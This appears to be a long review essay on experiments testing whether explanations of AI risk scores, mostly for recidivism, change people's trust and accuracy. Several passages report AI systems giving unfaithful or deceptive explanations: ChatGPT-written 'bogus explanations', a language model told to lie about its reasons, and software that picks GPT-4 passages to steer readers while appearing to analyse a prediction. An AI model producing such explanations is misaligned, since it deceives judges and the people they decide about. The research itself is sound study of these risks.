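Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). The table shows how much each change raised the average answer in the two tasks where one group had the advantage:

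| Group | Alignment, when F-score is high | Alignment, when F-score is low | High F-score, when aligned | High F-score, when unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors on X-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students on butterfly sex (experts) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students on X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors on butterfly sex (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

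Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on alignment and laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong, because alignment had a large and statistically significant effect in every comparison, including both groups' answers about monarchs and viceroys. One doctor wrote that seeing the highlights in the right place "is more important than any F value stats". The doctors who cared about alignment in X-rays ignored it in butterflies they had not learned to recognise, so the effect comes from knowing the subject rather than from being a doctor.

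The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. The F-score had a significant effect in only one of their four comparisons, the 0.80 in the bottom row, and that result is significant only after correcting an error in the paper. Because the researchers ran 36 tests, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014, but the paper prints 0.0001. The p-value for the 0.80 was 0.0008, which is below the correct threshold but above the printed one. Among the students looking at X-rays, neither property had a clear effect.

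A low F-score may not be a good reason for laypeople to reject a model. The score measures how good the explanation is, and a model that is 97% accurate can have a bad explanation.

A highlight in the wrong place is a good reason to worry about the model if the F-score is 0.95, but an expert should disregard the highlight's location if the score is 0.05, because it then gives almost no information about the model. In practice, a low score reduced the effect of alignment by only 10% to 39% across the four groups of experts, which include both groups who had learned to tell monarchs from viceroys. People mostly went on judging the model by the picture, even though the low score was a nearly explicit warning that the picture was meaningless.

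Judges are likely to behave more like the experts, because they have firm views about which facts make a defendant dangerous. But the doctors were comparing the highlights with anatomy, which they understood correctly. Judges' views about the causes of reoffending are less reliable, so an explanation that matches those views is weaker evidence that the model is sound. The result also casts doubt on whether courts could solve the problem by printing a faithfulness score next to each explanation. The experiment can't establish that this would fail, because it had 44 participants and used invented models and images instead of criminal records, but it is a reason to test such a score before relying on it.

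### Explanations that failed to raise trust

Han's experiment and the bail experiment show that people prefer a model with a convincing explanation to the same model with an unconvincing one. Neither experiment included people who judged a model without an explanation, so they can't show whether a convincing explanation makes people trust a model more than they would with no explanation.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) included that comparison. Participants sorted 15 tweets into offensive and not offensive on their own, then sorted them again while seeing a model's predictions. The model was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and the screen highlighted four words that had determined the prediction, four random words, or none. Each of the 286 participants included in the analysis saw only one of these nine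 combinations.

To check faithfulness, the researchers deleted everything except the highlighted words and ran the models again. The models repeated 97% to 100% of their original predictions when the highlights were the decisive words, and 72% to 77% when they were random words. Guessing would match about 50%. The random highlights were therefore poor explanations, but they occasionally included an important word.

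Participants then answered a 19-item questionnaire about their trust, with these average scores:

| Model's accuracy | No explanation | Decisive words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Explanations never raised stated trust. For the best model, both the decisive words and the random words lowered it, and for the middling model only the random words did. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that even the decisive words disappointed people, because a model relies on statistical patterns that don't look like human reasons. If they are right, faithful explanations can reduce trust because people find them implausible.

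Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. No version of a less accurate model got a higher trust score than any version of a more accurate one. Participants could judge accuracy because they had already read the tweets and could see when a prediction was absurd. Judges usually can't do this with risk scores, because they learn the outcome much later or never. They may therefore lack the protection that accuracy seems to have given participants, and their trust would then depend more on the explanation.

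People's behaviour also differed from the trust they reported. The researchers counted how often participants abandoned a correct answer to follow a wrong prediction. For the 97% accurate model, people who saw the decisive words highlighted did this most, although they reported less trust than people who saw no explanation. Papenmeier's master's thesis, *Trust in automated decision making* (2019), gives the counts. The model was so accurate that many participants never saw it make a mistake. Of those who did, 4 out of 14 followed it with the decisive words highlighted, 2 out of 17 with random words highlighted, and 1 out of 23 with no explanation. The difference between 4 out of 14 and 1 out of 23 would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it is weak evidence at best.

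Random words are implausible as well as unfaithful, so this experiment couldn't show what happens when an unfaithful explanation sounds reasonable. Papenmeier and colleagues left that question for later research. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested it in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), using what they call "bogus explanations".

Their 80 participants each listened to clips from ten old Eurovision songs and guessed whether each song had come first or last in the contest. They then saw predictions that were presented as an AI system's but rigged to be right half the time. Half of the participants also read an explanation of each prediction. For each explanation, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why. The explanations were fluent but had no connection to how the predictions were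 made.

Of the 23 people who answered a question about plausibility, 16 called the explanations at least somewhat plausible. Of those 16, five thought the system had too little information to do well, and one noticed that different explanations contradicted each other. Nobody pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, even though the researchers had told participants that the system had only the artist, country and lyrics.

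Yet the explanations didn't make people follow the predictions. When a prediction contradicted someone's first answer, participants switched only 8% of the time, with or without explanations. Ten of the 40 people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven of the 40 with them. But people with explanations reported more trust, with a median score of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for people without them.

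None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The explanations were also less convincing than they could have been, because the researchers deliberately chose random lyrics to leave some clues that something was wrong. Spillner and colleagues also acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer about a song may be stubborn. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that bogus explanations are harmless. It does contradict the idea that a plausible explanation automatically persuades people, and it is another example of stated trust and behaviour changing in different directions.

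Other evidence on empty or false explanations is mixed. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review of 21 studies, mentions one that found little difference in trust between real explanations and "placebic" ones, which contain no information. The review also found that only 3 of the 17 studies with explanations had asked people whether they trusted the explanation itself, rather than the model. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people trusted a language model less when the researchers had told it to lie about its reasons. People may have sensed the unfaithfulness, or the lies may just have been less convincing. The study assumed, without checking, that the model's other explanations were faithful.

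The stakes could also matter. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in which people granted small requests about as readily for a meaningless reason as for a real one. When the request was larger, the content of the reason mattered. If the same is true of risk scores, judges may examine explanations more closely than people sorting tweets or guessing about songs. But close reading would catch only visible faults, and the law students' explanations had none.

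### Testing both properties for criminal risk

No published experiment appears to vary plausibility and faithfulness independently for criminal risk scores, although a small or recent one may exist. The closest in subject matter is by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, who asked people to estimate jail terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from a model. They varied the model's accuracy and whether its explanations were human-like. People trusted the more accurate model more, but human-like explanations generally made no difference. Human-like explanations may well be more plausible, but the experiment did not vary how faithful they were, and participants estimated punishments rather than criminal risk.

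The bail experiment is closer in design, but it included only two of the four combinations of plausibility and faithfulness. The explanations that omitted race and gender were plausible but unfaithful, while the one that included them was implausible but largely faithful. Testing the other two combinations would require another model that used earlier jail stays and missed court dates. Some participants would read a faithful explanation of that model, and others would read a false one that attributed its predictions to race.

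However, if participants could only read the explanation, the result would be predictable, because the same words are equally convincing whether or not they are true of the model. The students who saw the most popular explanation in the bail experiment would presumably have approved just as often if it had been true.

Faithfulness can affect people's answers only if they can detect it. Han's participants had a score, and the six law students could question the model. A third experiment could show participants a long series of defendants with the model's predictions, and test whether they notice predictions that don't fit the explanation. This would be the most realistic test for judges, who see many risk scores but usually can't run the model. It would also be hard, because the bail explanation that people trusted most had a fidelity of 98.2%. A judge who carefully applied it to every defendant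 would find a contradiction about once in 56 cases, and might well assume that she had made a mistake.

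## Experiments that measure decisions made with explained risk scores

Experiments have not shown that explaining risk scores helps people predict recidivism more accurately. People who saw explanations predicted about as well as people who saw only the model's output, even when they called the explanations useful. If explanations did improve predictions, courts would have a practical reason to provide them, whether or not people found them convincing.

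### One risk score with four kinds of explanation

Ibrahim and colleagues analysed answers from 559 crowd workers, who each estimated the risk of 30 defendants on a scale from 0 to 10. One of the six groups saw only the defendants' details, which included race and gender, although the model used neither. Another group also saw the model's score, and the other four saw the score with an explanation.

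The team converted the estimates to probabilities and scored them with the formula that Green and Chen used to set bonuses, 1 − (estimate − outcome)². The team then worked out how far each group had moved from the average score of people who saw no prediction towards the model's own score:

gain = (group's score − unaided score) / (model's score − unaided score)

A gain of 0 means a group did no better than unaided people, and a gain of 1 means the group did as well as the model, which scored 0.80.

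| What participants saw besides the defendant's details | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and all inputs, in order of importance | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and the strongest input in each direction | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Score and "diverse" counterfactuals (any input could change) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score and "selective" counterfactuals (only age, prior convictions and level of charge could change) | 0.74 | 0.38 |

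All four groups that saw explanations did significantly better than unaided people, but none did significantly better than the group that saw only the score. Their gains were all slightly smaller than that group's, which may just be noise.

Seeing the model's score may have helped people largely by making their guesses less extreme, rather than by showing them which defendants were riskier. The figures imply that unaided people scored about 0.71. Someone who answered 5 for every defendant without reading anything would score 0.75, because every estimate would be off by 0.5, giving a squared error of 0.25. That is a gain of roughly 0.45, the same as in the group shown diverse counterfactuals.

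Participants rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.21 out of 5 on average, where 3 means "moderately" useful, except for the group with selective counterfactuals, which averaged 2.85. People who found the explanations more useful did not make more accurate estimates in any group. Participants' confidence in their performance was also unrelated to how well they had done.

People followed the model more closely when it happened to be accurate for the 30 defendants they saw. This was true in every group that saw the score, so the effect didn't depend on having an explanation.

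Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that different explanations serve different purposes. Accuracy ratings matched the model's actual accuracy only among people shown diverse counterfactuals, and fairness ratings matched its actual fairness only among people shown every input. These were the only two positive results in 20 tests of whether people could judge themselves or the model, or adjust to its fairness. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

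Participants' prior beliefs also affected their answers. In every group that saw the model's score, participants lowered it more for Black defendants than for white ones. One participant wrote that they had assumed the algorithm would reflect systemic racism, so they had lowered its scores for African Americans. This adjustment may have been reasonable, because a model trained on arrests can inherit the effects of uneven policing. Race was not among the model's inputs, so the explanations could not have prompted the adjustment by naming it.

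### When the model was wrong

Ibrahim and colleagues also looked at the cases the model got wrong, where defendants with high scores were not arrested again or defendants with low scores were. On these cases, people who saw diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than people who saw only the score. People who saw any of the other three kinds of explanation did not.

The researchers found only that three of the explanations failed to help, which they take as a sign that some explanations "could legitimize or disguise inaccurate and unfair AI predictions". The results don't show this. If an explanation disguised mistaken predictions, people who saw it would do worse on those cases than people who saw the score alone, and the researchers report no such decline.

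It is also unclear whether diverse counterfactuals helped people recognise mistakes. The group that saw them did better when the model was wrong, but its overall score was no higher than that of the group with the score alone (0.75 against 0.76). It must therefore have done worse when the model was right, which is what happens when people simply trust a model less. Suppose the model gives five defendants a score of 8, and the police later arrest four of them:

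| Answer for all five | Score for each of the four arrested | Score for the one not arrested | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Somebody who answers 6 every time does much better on the model's one mistake, although she has no idea which defendant it concerns.

Participants' comments give this interpretation some support. One person had started ignoring the counterfactuals because they involved "really high numbers of other convictions", strange crimes or extreme differences in age. People who see such explanations could easily lose some confidence in the score too. But this group's accuracy ratings matched the model's actual accuracy, which suggests that they had learned something about when to trust it. The result may also be due to chance, because testing four kinds of explanation at the usual 5% threshold gives a 19% chance of at least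 one positive result even if none has any effect.

### What participants disliked about the explanations

People who saw counterfactuals had more complaints, and more specific ones, than people who saw attributions. One objected that the counterfactuals described "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". People who saw selective counterfactuals disliked the emphasis on age, although participants in every group often said they had considered age themselves. Complaints about attributions mostly came from people who disagreed about whether a particular input raised or lowered someone's risk.

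Another participant thought that the algorithm was "off base" because it would have given a defendant a lower score if he had had more juvenile misdemeanour charges. This explanation was probably accurate, since the software selected examples that reversed the model's prediction. But it generated them at random, and one example could change several inputs at once. Suppose it changes Cole, the invented 22-year-old from earlier sections, into a man of 40 with two juvenile misdemeanours. The model might predict low risk because of his age, while the misdemeanours make no difference or even raise his score slightly. A reader could easily conclude from this accurate explanation that juvenile offending lowers the score, which would be false.

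One person thought the algorithm had given quite different scores to defendants who differed only in race. The model could not have done that, so the defendants must have differed in some other way.

Some participants did use the explanations sensibly. One kept forgetting to consider age until an explanation mentioned it. Another gave a lower estimate if the defendant was close to the age at which the model would have changed its prediction. This is a reasonable use of a counterfactual, because defendants just above and just below a cutoff are unlikely to differ much in how dangerous they are.

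### Letting people experiment with the model

Liu and colleagues suspected that people would learn more from an explanation if they could query it. Their participants predicted recidivism for people in the COMPAS data, or predicted whether defendants in a larger US Department of Justice dataset would be arrested or miss court while on pretrial release. That dataset covers 40,551 people arrested between 1990 and 2009.

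Some participants saw a static explanation, in which colours showed whether each input had pushed the prediction up or down. Others could also read the weight on each input and change the defendant's details with sliders and menus, such as raising Cole's age from 22 to 35, to see whether the prediction changed. Both versions were faithful because the models were linear and the explanations came directly from their weights. Participants with the interactive version could test this themselves.

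Before making 20 predictions, most participants completed five or six training examples. After each example, they had to name one input that raised the prediction and one that lowered it.

People had room to improve. Without help, they were right 60.0% of the time on the COMPAS data and 60.9% on the pretrial data, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were right 65.5% and 68.4% of the time, respectively, on defendants similar to those in their training data.

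On both datasets, participants with interactive explanations were more likely than those with static ones to call the assistance useful, but they were no more accurate. When asked which features mattered, they were more likely to concentrate on age and race and less likely to identify the inputs that most affected the model. They were also wrong more often when they disagreed with the model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations may reinforce people's existing biases. This is a reasonable concern about race, but attention to age is harder to call a bias, because age helps predict arrests and the researchers deliberately made half of the test cases young defendants. They describe this part of the study as exploratory, and participants may have been thinking about what causes reoffending rather than what the model used. The mistakes people made when they disagreed with the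 model are better evidence that the interactive version misled them. Participants liked having a faithful explanation and the means to test it, but these did not give them a more accurate picture of the model.

Liu and colleagues trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 (26 for the COMPAS data), then tested them on younger defendants as well. A court would do something similar if it used a tool on a population that differed from the one its developers had studied. The models were about 10 percentage points less accurate for the younger defendants. People agreed with the models less often about these defendants, and in particular followed fewer of the models' wrong predictions. They occasionally did slightly better than the models. For the older defendants, people with a model's help tended to do worse than the model alone.

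This suggests that people can help with cases a model is poorly equipped to handle. But the study mainly compared two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that either kind was responsible.

### Yes-or-no predictions with feedback

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) tested 300 crowd workers. Half used the COMPAS data to predict recidivism, and half used census records to predict whether a person had a high income. For each task, a third of the participants saw no prediction, a third saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. Everyone did 10 practice cases and 50 test cases, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

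The explanation was an "anchor", an if-then rule that lists enough facts about a person to fix the model's prediction regardless of their other details. Cole's anchor might be "if the defendant is under 24 and has more than two prior convictions, predict a new arrest". If the rule holds, changing the type of offence or his juvenile record would not change the prediction.

People predicting recidivism without help were right 63.7% of the time. The model was right 69.2% of the time, but showing people its predictions did not significantly improve their accuracy, with or without an explanation. When people predicted income, a task on which the model was right 84% of the time, seeing its predictions helped them, but adding explanations made no significant further difference.

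People given explanations were clearly more accurate about income than people given no help. The improvement probably came from the predictions, but without the group that saw only the prediction, the researchers would have credited it to the explanations.

Explanations also had no significant effect on how often people followed the model or how confident they felt. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change that. One comparison weakly suggests that explanations did harm. When predicting recidivism, 10 of the 50 people who saw only the model's predictions were more accurate than the model, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw explanations. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

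The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations. With 50 people per group and the variation in accuracy that the paper reports, it could reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more. The model was only 5.5 points more accurate than unaided people, so an explanation would have had to close nearly the whole gap for the experiment to be likely to detect a benefit. Ma and colleagues' recidivism experiment had the same problem.

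### Where the experiments agree and differ

Two other experiments tested explained risk predictions. Wang and Yin (2021) asked people to predict recidivism and types of forest cover. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), a different paper from their two discussed earlier, covered pretrial risk and loans. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists both among the studies in which people given explanations did not outperform both the model and unaided people.

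The five experiments largely agree that people rarely predict better than the model alone. Participants in Ibrahim's experiment did worse than the model, as did most of Alufaisan's. Liu's participants beat it only occasionally and by a small margin. A court that wanted only accurate forecasts would have done about as well, or better, by using the model's output directly.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that explanations did not make Green and Chen's participants more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same in their own work, as did Alufaisan and colleagues.

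The prediction itself helped in Ibrahim's experiment, but made no significant difference to recidivism predictions in Alufaisan's. The type of answer participants gave may explain the difference. If a participant lowers her estimate from 9 to 6 after seeing the model's score, and the defendant is not arrested again, her estimate has become much more accurate. In a yes-or-no task, she would have wrongly answered "yes" both times. Judges deciding whether to hold or release someone face a task closer to the yes-or-no one, although many first see a risk estimate.

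The studies also differed in when participants saw the model's prediction. Ibrahim's participants saw it along with the defendant's details, whereas Wang and Yin recorded people's own answers before showing them the model's. Green and Chen compared several procedures. According to Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people in Green and Chen's study did better when they had to answer before seeing the prediction. Explanations did not help, and neither did feedback on whether participants had been right.

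### Reasons written by a language model

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write reasons for the predictions of a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. The random forest was right 62% of the time about recidivism and 76% of the time about income. GPT-4 received each person's details and the prediction, but no information about how the random forest worked.

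For each input, GPT-4 wrote a short passage on how that input might have contributed to the prediction. In one case, it wrote that a felony charge makes reoffending more likely because felonies "are associated with more severe criminal behavior". Li and colleagues acknowledge that these passages don't necessarily reflect what the random forest did. They told GPT-4 that the study's purpose was "enhancing human trust in AI system advice through reasonable explanations", so they were asking for plausible explanations.

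In the first experiment, 150 people predicted recidivism and 134 predicted income, each for 15 cases. Some saw only the random forest's prediction, and some also read all of GPT-4's passages together. Others read the passages one at a time, in random order, and said whether they agreed with each. Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance did not differ significantly between these groups on either task.

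For the second experiment, the researchers wrote software that chose which passages to show. It worked in three steps:

1. It estimated what a person would decide without help, and combined this with the random forest's prediction to produce a "target" answer. In the researchers' tests, the combination was generally more accurate than either the person or the random forest.
2. It used data from the first experiment to estimate how each passage would affect the person's decision, and showed the passages most likely to lead to the target answer.
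3. It stopped when further passages were unlikely to help.

In the recidivism task, which had 397 participants in six groups, this adaptive version led to more accurate decisions than showing the passages all at once, in random order, or in order of their importance to the random forest as estimated by LIME. Li and colleagues do not list decisions in this task as significantly more accurate than those made with the random forest's prediction alone, though they report that advantage for the income task.

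The clearest benefit for recidivism was a fall in overreliance. People with the adaptive version followed fewer wrong predictions than people who saw only the prediction. They also agreed with the wrong predictions less often than people who had never seen them. Underreliance did not change significantly. The random forest was wrong in only about 38% of cases, so reducing overreliance would not necessarily raise overall accuracy by a detectable amount.

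The software did this by choosing which reasons for and against the prediction to show. When the target answer matched the random forest's prediction, 64% of the first passages it showed supported that prediction, compared with 23% when the target differed. People who read mostly contrary reasons were in effect given a different opinion, although it looked like an analysis of the prediction.

Li's software resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical software, which improved decisions by showing sensible words only beside correct predictions. Li's software could only imperfectly estimate which predictions were wrong, but that was enough to change decisions. Choosing passages for their effect on the reader worked better than choosing them for their importance to the random forest, even in a follow-up that equalised the number of passages.

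No group saw the target answer on its own, so the experiment can't show whether the passages themselves were useful. A plain warning such as "this prediction is probably wrong" might have worked as well, and would have been more honest about where the information came from.

Li and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the passages and the random forest often doesn't matter, because the passages can make people think more carefully about the case. They accept that it matters if people want to understand the model, since the passages may hide its biases. They also warn that someone could use the same method to make judges harsher towards a particular group. This would only require a different target answer, and the judges would still be reading sensible reasons.

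### Too little attention

These results may be disappointing because people barely read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues found evidence of this when they asked people to predict which university students would drop out. The 283 participants in their analysis each judged 15 students, first on their own and then after seeing a model's suggestion. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and any explanation of it.

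In part of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and only 13% of participants complied. This probably understates how much people read, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the suggestion confirmed everyone's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that didn't.

The recidivism experiments show similar signs. In Alufaisan's study, adding an explanation to the prediction did not noticeably increase the time people took. Participants in Ma's experiment seem to have spent only a few seconds on each defendant.

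But inattention can't be the whole reason. Liu's participants had to answer questions about the explanations during training, and some could then test the model themselves. Some of Li's participants had to agree or disagree with individual passages. These measures should have made people pay more attention, yet accuracy did not improve.

Paying more attention to an explanation can also make people more likely to be persuaded by it without helping them judge whether the prediction is right. Spillner and colleagues presented the same information as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. People given text took about four times as long over the suggestion as people given no explanation, and were much more likely to change their answers. Among those with no AI experience who disagreed with the suggestion and then read a text explanation, 76.7% switched when the model was right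 and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants with AI experience switched less often after reading text, in 51.1% of cases when the model was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. These rates were close to the averages for all participants (48% and 34%).

These percentages come from small subgroups, and the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. If the pattern holds for risk scores, longer and more readable explanations could lead inexperienced users to follow good and bad predictions almost equally often.

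### No way to check the answer

Fok offers a different reason, which is that explanations improve decisions only if they let people check the answer. Suppose a model predicts that a maze can be solved. A person who doubts the prediction has to solve the maze herself, which may take a long time. If the model also draws the route, she can trace it and see at once whether it crosses a wall.

An explanation of a risk score does not let a judge check whether the prediction is correct. A judge who learns that Cole's age added 12 percentage points to his predicted risk still cannot check whether the police will arrest him again. The prediction can be wrong even when the reason for it is sensible. Fok adds that human behaviour is partly unpredictable, so even someone who completely understood the model and the defendant could not be sure of the outcome.

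Fok supports this argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. The explanations allowed people to check the answer in five of them, and in all five, people working with the model did better than either did alone. In 21 of the others, people working with the model did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, but it was unclear whether the explanations helped, because people did equally well with only the predictions and the model's confidence.

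The pattern may be too neat, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and the studies' results were already published when they did. The table also simplifies what participants saw. It lists the explanations in both Alufaisan's and Liu's experiments as "feature importance", although Alufaisan's used if-then rules and Liu's let some participants change the inputs. Still, neither seems to let people check a forecast about a defendant's future, so the classification seems right for recidivism even if it is debatable for other tasks.

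Fok also argues that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to a single decision of this kind. A route through a maze is equally useful whether or not the model found it that way. Conversely, a list of a large model's weights may be perfectly faithful but useless for checking an answer. Fok does think faithful explanations can help with audits and with finding faults in a model. This suggests that explanations of risk scores may be more useful to someone who examines a tool before a court adopts it than to a judge deciding one defendant's case.

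Even in Cole's case, a lawyer can check the attribution for factual errors. If it lists three prior convictions and the lawyer knows that a court overturned one, the lawyer can show that the score is based on a false record. The experiments could not measure this benefit because participants knew nothing about the defendants beyond the details on the screen.

### Little information left to add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) point out in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that software calculates an explanation from the person's details and the model's prediction, so the explanation adds no new facts for someone who already has both. They prove that an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how the details and predictions relate to outcomes, would do equally well without the explanation. If she can see everything the model uses, she doesn't need the prediction either.

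People are not ideal decision-makers, so an explanation may still help them use facts they overlooked, as it did for the participant who kept forgetting about age. The possible benefit is limited by how much useful information people have failed to use. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that, before testing an explanation, researchers measure how well a perfect decision-maker could do with the available facts and how much of that people achieve without an explanation.

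They applied this method to two published studies. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their judgments captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. Highlighting the words that had influenced a model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. They already did this well, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

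Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The margins of error overlap, so the faithful highlights may have been no better than the random ones. This is another reason not to treat better decisions as evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Guo and colleagues did not analyse recidivism, but the other experiments allow a rough estimate. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time in Alufaisan's and Liu's experiments. Unaided people were already 59% to 71% of the way from 50% to the model's accuracy, so the model was only 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points more accurate than they were. A perfect decision-maker might do somewhat better than these models, but probably not by much, since simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well on criminal records. Recidivism therefore seems closer to the product reviews than to the hotel reviews. An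 explanation can't add much if a few facts about a defendant contain little information about his future and people already use most of it.

This reasoning works less well for Ibrahim's experiment, where unaided people scored about 0.71 and the model scored 0.80. People had a lot of room to improve, and adding explanations to the score didn't help them further. But they also did worse unaided than someone who answered 5 every time. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because the researchers could have improved people's answers just by telling them how common the outcome was. An attribution for Cole lists what makes him differ from the average defendant but doesn't include that figure, so it is of little use to a reader who misjudges how often the average defendant is arrested again.

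Guo and colleagues reject Fok's claim that explanations must let people check the answer, and the hotel review results partly support them. Accuracy rose with highlighted words, even though those words don't prove that a review is fake. However, the two papers use different standards. Fok asks when a person and a model together outperform either alone, whereas Guo and colleagues ask whether an explanation improves a person's decisions at all, so an explanation could meet their standard but not Fok's.

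For recidivism, the two arguments lead to much the same prediction, that explanations will rarely improve forecasts made from the same few facts the model used. Explanations could help more when the person making the forecast has relevant information that the model lacks, such as that Cole has just started a job. From an explanation that lists the model's six inputs, a judge could at least see that the score doesn't account for his job. The only information of this kind that participants in these experiments received was each defendant's race and gender.

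## Evidence from legal and police professionals and from courts

Most experiments on explained risk scores used crowd workers or students, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students came closest to legal practice. Professionals, by contrast, have training, see the same tool repeatedly, and may be blamed when someone they release reoffends. Studies of prison staff and judges show that they follow risk scores selectively, sometimes for reasons unrelated to accuracy. However, hardly any studies of professionals have tested an explanation.

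### Prison staff in Catalonia

Catalonia's Justice Department has used an instrument called RisCanvi since 2010. Staff assess most prisoners every six months by filling in 43 items from records and interviews. A team then makes a decision based on the items and the scores. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) examined the score for violent reoffending, which uses 23 of the items. Experts had picked the original weights by hand. The researchers replaced them with weights a statistical model learned from 597 cases, which raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.76.

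Their participants were 541 crowd workers living in Catalonia, 25 data scientists or data science students, 4 criminology students, and 39 professionals recruited through the Justice Department. Everyone judged 11 cases, which the researchers made by mixing details of similar prisoners. Participants read the 23 items, estimated the risk and named the three items they considered most important. Those outside the control groups then saw the model's prediction next to their own and could change their answer.

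People with a background in criminology or prison work changed their estimates in 37% of cases, compared with 26% for crowd workers and 13% for data scientists. This is surprising because earlier research cited in the paper suggests that experienced people are more inclined to depart from an algorithm's advice. The experts may have changed their estimates more often because their first ones were generally further from the model's. Some also believed they were using the real RisCanvi, although the introduction had told them otherwise, so they may have relied on it as a tool they already knew.

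The table shows how well participants' estimates separated people who reoffended from people who didn't, measured by AUC. Some participants saw risk as a percentage, and others saw a score out of 10 that ranked the person against other prisoners.

| Participants | Percentage: before | Percentage: after | Score out of 10: before | Score out of 10: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, second round (129) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
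| Crowd workers, third round (131) | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Professionals, first group (25) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Professionals, second group (14) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Portela and colleagues conclude that professionals generally perform better than crowd workers, but the professionals did so only after seeing the model's prediction as a percentage. The scores for the two professional groups' first estimates average about 0.61, almost the same as the crowd workers' 0.60. The later advantage also rests on only 11 people. Three reoffended and eight did not, which makes 24 pairs to rank, so a rise from 0.64 to 0.77 means ranking about three more pairs correctly.

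It is also unclear how much the model helped. In the same two rounds, the 34 crowd workers who never saw a prediction scored 0.65, about as well as those who revised their estimates after seeing one. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expected help may have put less effort into their first estimates. The study had no control group of professionals, so part of the professionals' improvement could have the same cause.

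Only one group, 99 crowd workers in the first round, seems to have seen anything like an explanation. According to the paper's appendix, they also saw which inputs mattered most to the prediction. Their AUC rose by 0.03, compared with 0.02 for 100 people who saw only a risk category. The professionals saw only the prediction.

A faithful explanation might have puzzled them. In the researchers' model, alcohol dependence has a weight of −0.89 and a violent current offence −0.74, so both lower the predicted risk of violence. The experts who designed RisCanvi had given each +3. A psychologist who read that a violent offence had reduced a prisoner's risk would probably suspect a mistake. Such weights can occur when inputs overlap. Someone in prison for a violent offence will often also have a history of violence, which has a weight of +0.75, so the two nearly cancel out.

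### How professionals override a score

Portela and colleagues also held discussions with 13 participants, including six who worked with the Justice Department, most of them psychologists. When the model's prediction differed from theirs, data scientists said they moved their estimate halfway towards it. Professionals sometimes did the same, but kept their own estimate when they felt confident about it. Many participants admitted that they had rushed through the first few cases, but said they slowed down and reconsidered when the model's prediction was far from theirs, even without an explanation.

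Professionals also described a way to override the real RisCanvi without openly disagreeing with it. They sometimes "compensate" for a high answer on one item with a low answer on another, so that the final score matches what they think the prisoner deserves. A psychologist who considers a man less dangerous than his record suggests could, for example, answer "maybe" instead of "yes" for hostility and see whether the score drops. She would agree with the result because she chose it. An explanation that lists her answers would be faithful to the model, and she would find it convincing, but it would mislead a judge who took those answers for independent facts.

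The psychologists worried that judges might disregard their reports in favour of the score. When asked how much they wanted to automate, 48% of the experts preferred a system that suggests one risk level and lets them enter a different one. Another 38% wanted it to suggest several options and let them choose. Most groups wanted slightly less automation after the experiment, but the second group of professionals wanted slightly more.

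Experts and laypeople also disagreed about which items matter. Experts more often picked things that can change, such as a poor response to psychological treatment, while crowd workers and data scientists more often picked fixed facts, such as a history of violence. An explanation that lists only past offences might therefore satisfy a crowd worker but seem incomplete to a prison psychologist, so crowd workers' ratings of plausibility may not apply to professionals.

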